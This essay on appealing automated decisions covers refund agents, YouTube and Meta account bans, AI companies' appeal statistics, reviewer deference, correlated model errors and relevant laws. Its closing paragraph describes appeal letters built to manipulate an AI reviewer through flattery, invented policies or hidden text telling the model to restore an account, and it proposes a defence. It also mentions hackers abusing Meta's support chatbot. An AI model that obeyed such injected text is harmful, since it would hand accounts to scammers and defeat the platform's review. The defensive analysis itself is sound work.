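The framework from Freiesleben and colleagues works best when the company wants the right answer. A bank that refuses a good borrower loses the interest, so both sides gain from correcting the mistake, but a shop that wrongly refuses Leila a refund keeps her $240. Freiesleben and colleagues leave such conflicts to later research. Huang and Grote assume that the two sides are opponents, which is closer to how refunds work. Rivers's adverse inference would be useful here. If the shop can't produce the record of a step, the reviewer should assume that the agent got that step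 wrong, which would give the shop a reason to keep good records.

### What the customer should see

The Robodebt recipients, Facebook users and Seattle drivers mostly asked for the facts behind the decision, a way to send evidence and a person who would help. An explanation of how the model works would not have given them any of these.

A decent refusal would tell Leila:

- which order the agent looked at, and the dates it used
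- that it treated her message as a return of unwanted goods, with the wording of that rule and of the rule for faulty goods
- that a fraud check also counted against her, and which past refunds it used
- that the shop has marked her account, and what follows from the mark
- how to correct any of this, attach evidence and reach a person

California will soon help with the last of these. From 1 January, businesses there must try to connect a customer who is using a chatbot to a person within 15 minutes or else call back, according to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026). But an employee who can see only the refusal, and not the rest of the file, can do little more than repeat it.

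Some of the record should stay with the reviewer. If the shop publishes the limit of 0.6 and lets people query the fraud model freely, a thief can adjust his claims until they pass. Huang and Grote say that people who are already well placed are the most likely to game such a system, and that unlimited queries can let somebody reconstruct the model or infer private information from it. Capping the number of queries reduces these risks but also hides some mistakes.

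Telling customers what the shop has on file about them carries much less risk of gaming, because a thief already knows which refunds he has claimed. But it can affect other people's privacy. Two of the three refunds belong to Leila's neighbour, who may not want her to know what he bought or sent back. The shop can give her the dates and ask whether the refunds were hers, without naming him or the goods.

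The records are also a privacy risk, since they hold messages, addresses and suspicions of fraud. The shop should keep them until the time to appeal has passed and any appeal is over, then delete them. If it deletes them sooner, the adverse inference should apply.

### Which decisions deserve an appeal

People should be able to appeal against an agent's decision when the result harms them, but not against each of the dozens of small choices it makes in a run, such as the order in which it opens two databases. For Leila, the harmful results are the refusal and the high-risk mark on her account. The mark may be more harmful because it could block her next purchase or refund, she doesn't know about it, and it could easily remain even if she wins her appeal over the coffee machine. She should be notified of the mark separately, and a reviewer who grants the refund should have to reconsider the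 mark too.

A decision needs more review when a mistake would do more harm or the company would find the harm harder to undo. Paying a refund a month late, with interest, repairs most of the harm, so the shop can refuse first and review afterwards. If the shop wants to report Leila to a fraud register that other shops use, it should review that decision first, because a correction may never reach everyone who saw the entry.

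For very small sums, a full review can be wasteful. Let *m* be the amount in dispute, *c* the cost of a review and *q* the share of appeals that deserve to succeed. Reviewing an appeal costs the shop *c* + *q* × *m* on average, and simply paying costs *m*, so paying is cheaper when

*m < c ÷ (1 − q)*

If a review costs $15 and half of the appeals are justified, the shop saves money by paying every appeal below $30 without looking at it. Customers would soon notice, so the shop would have to limit these payments to one or two a year for each customer and review the rest. It would also need another way to find its mistakes, such as checking a random sample of refusals, since it would not examine the appeals it pays automatically. A fault that wrongly denies $6 each to 100,000 people costs them $600,000, and hardly any of them will complain.

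Freiesleben and colleagues suggest that if a company can't give people what they need to contest a decision, it may be wrong to automate the decision at all. That rule would be excessive for a $6 refund, which the shop can pay, but it is reasonable for a school that wants software to accuse students of cheating. A student may lose a degree over the accusation, so a school that can't show her the evidence shouldn't let software accuse her.

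## Closed accounts and whether an AI may hear the appeal

Online platforms close millions of accounts a year, mostly with software, and some now use software to handle the appeals too. Leila's appeal over the coffee machine needed a reviewer who could find the first agent's mistakes. A second AI may repeat those mistakes, and so may an employee who trusts the first agent.

### YouTube's one-minute refusals

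YouTube closed about 12 million channels in 2025, according to Creator Handbook's *YouTube addresses AI moderation concerns after reporting 12 million channel terminations*. The company said most had broken its rules on spam, scams, impersonation and other deceptive or repetitive content.

In early November 2025, creators reported that YouTube had refused their appeals within minutes. PPC Land's *YouTube CEO defends AI moderation as creators lose channels overnight* contrasts these reports with a message of 8 November, in which YouTube's support team told another creator, who had been waiting since 1 October, that "appeals are manually reviewed so it can take time".

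YouTube's staff then spent a week rechecking channels whose owners had complained on social media. PPC Land's *YouTube addresses creator concerns on content moderation and appeals* reports that the company said it found no bug, upheld the vast majority of several hundred closures, and reversed a handful. Many of the channels had uploaded copied or auto-generated videos in bulk.

The recheck is reasonable evidence that most creators who complained publicly had broken the rules, although YouTube was judging its own decisions. A quick refusal also doesn't prove that nobody reviewed the appeal, since a person can recognise a channel full of copied videos in a minute. But a minute isn't enough for an unusual case, and a creator gets only one appeal, within a year of the closure. Anyone who writes again receives a standard email referring to the first refusal.

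For some creators, complaining on X has worked as a second appeal. Search Engine Journal's *YouTube AI Enforcement Questioned As Channels Get Restored* describes two channels, Final Verdict and The Dark Archive, that YouTube restored after their owners complained there. This favours people who already have an audience. The article also describes Chase Car, a channel about electric cars. Its owner says that software stopped the channel's advertising income, a human reviewer cleared it, and YouTube closed it for spam months later. A certified EU dispute body then ruled against the closure, but YouTube had not acted on the ruling when the owner last wrote. A successful appeal does little for a creator if the software can punish the same channel again without taking the earlier result into account.

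YouTube is now testing a warning stage. Oberoi (2026), in *Your favorite YouTube channel could suddenly appear blank*, reports that some channels facing closure for spam get 30 days to fix or remove the offending videos. They can also delete everything and keep their subscribers. This helps creators who broke the rules and know which videos did so, but a creator who did nothing wrong has to guess what to delete.

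### Meta's bans and its defence

In 2025 thousands of Facebook and Instagram users said Meta had falsely accused them of child sexual exploitation and banned them. The Annapurna Express' *Meta faces backlash over erroneous Instagram and Facebook bans*, a summary of BBC reporting, says that more than 36,000 people signed a petition and that users often had to pay for a subscription, Meta Verified, to reach a person. Meta admitted a problem with Facebook Groups but denied a wider one. It overturned some bans after journalists asked about them.

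Meta (2026) then announced in March that more advanced AI systems would take over much of its enforcement, but that people would keep "a key role" in the most critical decisions, such as appeals over disabled accounts. By June, large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, had replaced people for about half of all review requests. Wallace (2026), in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It’s automating more anyway*, cites the Financial Times for this figure and adds that Meta was aiming for 90% or more in some categories by the end of the year. These figures are compatible with the March announcement, because "a key role" could mean that a person decides every account appeal or merely that people supervise the system that does.

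Users' experiences suggest that many never reach a person. Camille Hanson and her husband, working from Portugal, taught English to nearly a million followers. The Next Web's *Meta’s AI is deleting accounts* (2026) reports that Meta flagged their accounts for fraud in March 2026, refused their appeal a week later and said they could not appeal again. Jasmine Ault of Toronto lost her 20-year-old Facebook profile in September. SmarterArticles' *A Chatbot Is Not an Appeal* (2026), drawing on Canadian press reports, says that Meta closed her case within minutes of her appeal and explained only that her account "doesn't follow our rules". When reporters asked about the case, Meta sent them a post about its AI support assistant.

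Meta's main defence is that its new tools make 13% fewer mistakes than its human staff and catch 10% more violations. It also told the New York Times that its older tools had banned the five accounts the newspaper asked about. That may mean the new AI wasn't responsible for those bans, but it doesn't explain why the appeals failed.

One of the five, Athenia Rodney, runs a Juneteenth organisation in New York. Hackers took over her accounts, and she then lost them over alleged child exploitation material. If the hackers posted it, a reviewer who looked only at the posts would uphold the ban, so the reviewer also needed to check who was logged in at the time.

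Human review can be faster when a court is involved. During Brazil's election in October 2026, President Lula's campaign complained to the electoral court that Meta was restricting the campaign's reach. Wallace reports that Meta listed 17 measures in reply, including human review within two hours of any automatic restriction on the presidential campaigns' advertising accounts. In the same month, Meta suspended the Instagram account of No Kings, an American protest coalition, for about 90 minutes on the day of its national protests. Meta first blamed unusually heavy posting. The next day it said that its security software had reacted to a Claude tool, an AI program reading profiles and hashtags in bursts. One automated system had apparently misclassified another as an attack, and such errors will become more common as people use AI agents to run their accounts.

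### An error rate with the wrong denominator

Meta publishes one figure for its mistakes. Its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) says it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of the hundreds of billions of items that people produced on Facebook and Instagram in a quarter. That could still mean nearly 100 million wrong removals for every 100 billion items. The figure covers posts, not accounts, and it is a share of everything posted, whereas an appellant wants to know what share of removals were wrong.

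Outside scrutiny of account bans has only just begun. The Oversight Board, which Meta funds to review its decisions about posts, first ruled on an account ban in June 2026. The Board's *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026) upheld the ban because the user had posted a journalist's face with a bullseye over it. The Board received more than 750 public comments, largely from people who didn't understand their own bans or thought them wrong. It found that one of Meta's help pages lists a 30-day restriction after five violations, while another page lists it after ten. It asked platforms to let users give written reasons for an appeal, to tell them what part automation played, and to prioritise human review in "edge cases".

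Edge cases are hard to pick out in advance, though. Rodney's would have looked like an easy case. The Board also can't hear appeals from banned users yet, because its charter and bylaws don't give it the authority. Meta referred this case to it. Michael McConnell, a Board member, says in *Accounts Pilot Case Upholds Meta's Decision But Shows Critical Improvements Needed* that Meta disables billions of accounts a year, many of them for entirely legitimate reasons.

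### What AI companies publish about their own bans

AI developers ban users too. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, reports its bans, appeals and reversals every six months. The table combines figures from Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025), its *System Trust and Reporting* (2025), and the January and July editions of *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). The last two columns are calculated from the others.

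| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Reversals | Appeals per 100 bans | Overturn rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3 | 4.2% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1 | 2.9% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5 | 10.6% |

Bans rose almost eightfold in the last period, and reversals rose about 25-fold. Anthropic may have banned more people wrongly, reviewed appeals more carefully, or reversed one bad batch of bans. The overturn rate doesn't show which of these happened. Many of the 11 million accounts whose owners didn't appeal may have belonged to spammers who opened new ones. Anthropic has also widened its description of its bans since 2025 to include breaches of its terms of service and of its rules on supported countries.

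Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) says that specially prompted or trained Claude models look for violations, and they do much of the detecting. For appeals, Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* says the company's Safeguards team "can further investigate", which leaves open whether a person reads every appeal. Anthropic lets most users banned for breaking the usage policy log in to export their data. That rule deserves copying, and one like it would have let Ault keep her photographs.

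OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, stated in its EU report for 2024 that a human agent reviews appeals against closed accounts. Its *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) is less clear about who decides, saying only that the company "may reassess" a decision, and gives no figures. On OpenAI's forum, rvarella asked in *Account Deactivated* why the company was refusing appeals when a bug had reportedly closed accounts by mistake. The reply confirmed "a known issue" that had wrongly deactivated some accounts. If users described the refusals accurately, reviewers upheld closures that the bug had caused.

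### Why a good reviewer may catch only 24% of mistakes

Suppose a reviewer who looks at a case afresh catches 80% of wrong bans. In 70% of cases, however, the reviewer doesn't look afresh and just repeats the first judgement. A wrong ban can then be caught only in the other 30%:

*share of mistakes caught = (1 − d) × r = 0.3 × 0.8 = 24%*

Here *d* is the share of cases in which the reviewer repeats the first judgement, and *r* is the share of mistakes a fresh look would catch. The formula is the same for human and AI reviewers, but they repeat mistakes for different reasons. A second AI does so because it learned from similar data and reads the same incomplete file. An employee does so because the screen shows "fraud: 97%", the queue is long and nobody gets into trouble for agreeing.

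| How often the reviewer repeats the first judgement | Mistakes caught if *r* is 80% | Mistakes caught if *r* is 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 24% | 28.5% |
| 35% | 52% | 62% |
| Never | 80% | 95% |

In the top row, a much better reviewer adds less than five percentage points, while halving the repetition adds 28. A company that replaces its appeal model with a more accurate one may therefore help hardly anyone if the new model errs on the same cases as the old one.

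Adding reviewers helps less than one might expect. If a second reviewer also repeats 70% of the time, but independently of the first, the two catch about 42% of the mistakes. If both repeat on the same cases, perhaps because those accounts look like spam, they catch 28.8%. Even a hundred reviewers of that kind couldn't catch more than 30%.

Reviewers who repeat the original decision also make a company's bans look more accurate than they are. Suppose 300 of 1,000 appeals are against wrong bans, and a fresh reviewer would mistakenly restore 10% of the 700 accounts that deserved their bans. The fresh reviewer reverses 310 decisions, restoring 240 wrongly banned accounts and 70 that deserved their bans. The reviewer who repeats the original decision 70% of the time, and otherwise judges afresh, reverses 93. The company could then say it upheld 91% of bans on appeal, although only 70% of them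 were right. YouTube's "vast majority" could come from accurate closures or from reviewers like this, and readers can't tell which from that phrase alone.

### How often do AI models make the same mistakes?

Different language models make the same mistakes far more often than chance would predict. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared models on several sets of test questions and found that they often chose the same wrong answer. Two models from different companies, Google and Writer, gave the same answer to more than 99% of the questions that both got wrong. The overlap was greater between more accurate models. This is a problem for appeals because a company will want its most accurate models both to make decisions and to hear appeals against them. *Great Models Think Alike and This Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel and colleagues, 2025) found that models used as judges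 give higher marks to models similar to themselves.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. Those that failed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

These figures measure how often two models that are both wrong give the same wrong answer, so they aren't estimates of *d*. An appeal against a ban has only one wrong answer, so two models that are both wrong will always agree. A platform needs to know how often its reviewing model is wrong when the first model was wrong, and it can find out only by testing both models on its own cases.

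In the Colombian results, however, at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. The majority answer was wrong on 15.7%, so some model had the right answer in roughly nine out of ten of the majority's mistakes. Disagreement between models is therefore a decent reason to send a case to a person, even though a vote is a poor way to decide it. This rule could lead to many unnecessary human reviews if the models also often disagree when the majority is right.

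### People who follow the machine

Humans can defer just as strongly. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists rated breast scans that came with suggested ratings, supposedly from an AI. The least experienced rated about 80% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 45%. Assuming both groups would have rated about 80% correctly without a suggestion, the least experienced repeated the AI's mistake about 75% of the time and the most experienced about 45%.

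A moderator with a daily quota probably defers to AI more than a radiologist, who has years of training and a patient's health at stake, but the radiology figures may not apply to moderators. Deference to software was also the problem in the Amsterdam ruling on Uber's dismissals. But reviewers can miss mistakes even without an AI to follow. In one sample, Home Office reviewers missed half of the wrong refusals, possibly out of loyalty to a colleague's decision or because they misread the rules in the same way.

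A platform can measure deference by giving reviewers bans it knows to be wrong, half with the first verdict showing and half without. If they catch 80% without the verdict and 24% with it, *d* is 1 − 24/80, or 70%. The same test works on a second AI, but hiding the verdict removes only part of the problem, because two models can misread the same post even when neither sees the other's answer.

### The case for each kind of reviewer

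An AI reviewer can read every appeal in full, at any hour and in nearly any language. Meta says its support assistant typically answers in under five seconds and that its new enforcement systems cover languages spoken by 98% of people online. Speed matters to a seller whose shop has been closed. An AI also doesn't get tired, and it can apply the same rule to the first appeal of the day and the thousandth. Using one spares staff from having to look at violent images.

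Accuracy is a weaker argument for letting an AI hear appeals than Meta suggests, because a less accurate reviewer can still correct more mistakes. Suppose people get 100 cases in 1,000 wrong and the AI, with 13% fewer mistakes, gets 87 wrong. If a second AI catches 24% of those 87, it corrects about 21. A person who gets 10% of cases wrong, but whose mistakes are unrelated to the first AI's, corrects about 78.

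People can also use discretion. They can notice that a rule makes no sense in an odd case, call the user, or ask for an identity document that the form doesn't list. An AI agent could be allowed to do some of this, but giving it the power to restore accounts makes it a target. The Next Web reports that in May 2026 hackers used Meta's customer-service chatbot to attack 34,000 Instagram accounts.

The value of being heard is harder to judge. More than 60,000 people signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and let a person review appeals, but people who sign petitions aren't typical users. In *"At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants"* (2020), Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios ran an online experiment on contesting moderation decisions. None of the appeal designs made people see the decision as fairer or more accountable than having no appeal at all. This is a reason to doubt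 that a friendlier form or chatbot will make people feel heard. It also suggests that platforms should judge their appeals mainly by how many mistakes they correct.

Cost is a fair objection to human review, but a weaker one than companies imply, because a company that can't afford to have people make every initial decision can often still afford to have them review the appeals. If each of Anthropic's 398,000 appeals took ten minutes, reviewing them all would take about 66,000 hours, or six months' work for about 74 people. At the same rate, having people decide all 11.4 million bans would take more than 2,000 people over the same period.

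### Let the AI restore accounts but not refuse appeals

Appeals can combine the strengths of AI and human review. An AI reads every appeal immediately and may restore the account. If it would refuse, the case goes to a person, who doesn't see what that AI or the one that closed the account decided.

Suppose 1,000 people appeal against wrong bans. The AI reviewer restores 240 accounts within seconds and sends the other 760 cases to a person. If that person can't see the earlier verdicts and catches 80% of the errors, another 608 users get their accounts back, for a total of 848. But if the person sees that two systems have already found against the user, repeats their verdict 70% of the time, and catches 80% of the errors in the remaining cases, only 182 more accounts are restored. The total is then 422, which is 426 fewer than when the verdicts are hidden.

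Hiding the AI's decision from the reviewer takes some effort, because anyone who works in the appeals department knows that every account in the queue has been banned. The platform could mix appeals with newly reported accounts, so that the reviewer has to judge each account on the evidence. After recording a decision, she can read the AI's reasons and change her mind if she missed something.

The rule will also lead the AI to restore some scammers' accounts, so platforms should check a random sample of its restorations and make sure each account goes back to its owner and not to a hacker. They should send accusations of child abuse straight to a person, because a mistake in either direction does the most harm in those cases.

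### What the law gives people

Europeans already have some right to a human reviewer. The Digital Services Act bans deciding complaints solely by software, and that ban should have covered the Hansons in Portugal. Other laws apply more widely, though none was written mainly for Facebook accounts.

| Law | What a person can ask for | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| EU: GDPR, Article 22 | Human intervention, a chance to give their side, and to contest the decision | Covers only decisions made solely by software that have legal or similarly serious effects |
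| EU: AI Act, Article 86 | An explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision | No right to a review, and covers only listed high-risk uses such as hiring and credit |
| UK: Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Information about the decision, a chance to respond, human intervention, and to contest the decision | Covers only significant decisions with no "meaningful human involvement" |
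| Colorado: AI Act, as passed in 2024 | To correct wrong data, and to appeal with human review if technically feasible | Covers "consequential" decisions on matters such as jobs, loans, housing and insurance |

Whether a ban is serious enough for Article 22 depends on what the account was for. A driver who loses a work account or a shop owner who loses the shop's page has a good claim, but someone who loses a page about their pet probably doesn't. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording the article to make it clearer that companies may automate decisions needed for a contract even if a person could make them. The proposal kept the right to human intervention.

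The EU's top court has made Article 22 harder to evade. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, it held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if lenders "draw strongly" on it. By that reasoning, Article 22 still applies when a bank employee makes the final decision but nearly always follows the score. This test is similar to checking how often a reviewer repeats the first judgement.

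The AI Act, as passed in 2024, set 2 August 2026 as the start date for Article 86. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the rules that define high-risk systems. The right in Article 86 depends on those definitions, so the proposal made it doubtful that the right would have practical effect from that date. In any case, the high-risk list includes managing workers but not banning social media users.

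Britain's 2025 Act loosened the old rule. Companies may now make most significant decisions entirely by software if they offer the safeguards in the table. The tighter restrictions apply mainly to sensitive data such as health records. Colorado passed a law offering more protection than most American states do, but its legislators have been postponing and revising it since before it took effect.

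None of the four laws specifies how long the human reviewer must spend on a case, or whether she may see the machine's verdict first. Under European regulators' guidance, the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. That rules out an employee who can only confirm decisions, but a reviewer with full authority who repeats the software's judgement 70% of the time would still meet the standard. A regulator could fix this without creating a new right, by requiring companies to run the test with planted cases and publish the result.

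### Appeals written by AI

People can also use AI to write their appeals. A chatbot can turn an angry paragraph into a clear letter, and American services such as Fight Health Insurance and Claimable draft appeals against refusals of medical treatment. This help should matter most to people who write poorly in the operator's language, like many of the Seattle drivers.

A tool's success rate is a poor measure of how good its letters are. Medicare Advantage insurers reverse about four in five of the refusals that patients appeal, so a service that won 80% of such cases might add nothing to a patient's chances. It could still help a great deal if its customers would not otherwise have appealed, as nearly nine in ten patients don't. A lottery for access to the tool among people who already intend to appeal, like the one suggested for Seattle's drivers, would show whether the letters themselves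 help.

Making it easier to appeal also increases the number of appeals, including hopeless ones. Ruth's insurer received 480 appeals a year, half of them justified. Suppose a free tool raises the appeal rate to 30% for everyone, so that the insurer gets 3,000 appeals, of which 600 are justified. If it hires enough reviewers, and still reverses 80% of the wrong refusals and pays in 70% of those cases, 336 people get their money instead of 134. If it can still read only 480 appeals properly and picks them at random, only 54 people get their money. The tool makes things worse unless the insurer's review capacity grows with it, which is a good argument for the AI reader that can grant appeals.

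Some platforms already punish people for excessive complaints. *DSA appeals do they work*, a blog analysis of the platforms' own EU data for the second half of 2025, counts about 1.65 million suspensions for "manifestly unfounded complaints", about 1.52 million of them by YouTube. The data don't show how many of those complaints AI wrote, and platforms may count differently. Appeals can also surge simply because there are more bans to appeal. Anthropic's appeals rose nearly eightfold in the first half of 2026, but so did its bans, and the number of appeals per 100 bans hardly changed.

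Punishing repeat complainers becomes riskier when everyone writes complaints with the same few chatbots. Ten thousand honest users may send almost identical letters, and a spam filter will flag them as a campaign. A platform should therefore judge whether a complaint is unfounded by the facts of the account, never by the style of the letter.

When AI is used both to write appeals and to review them, a letter may be written to manipulate the reviewing model. It can flatter the model, cite a policy that doesn't exist, or contain hidden text instructing the model to restore the account. Platforms can check for this by having another model reduce each appeal to its factual claims and evidence, then running the review on both versions. If only the full letter succeeds, a person should read the appeal.
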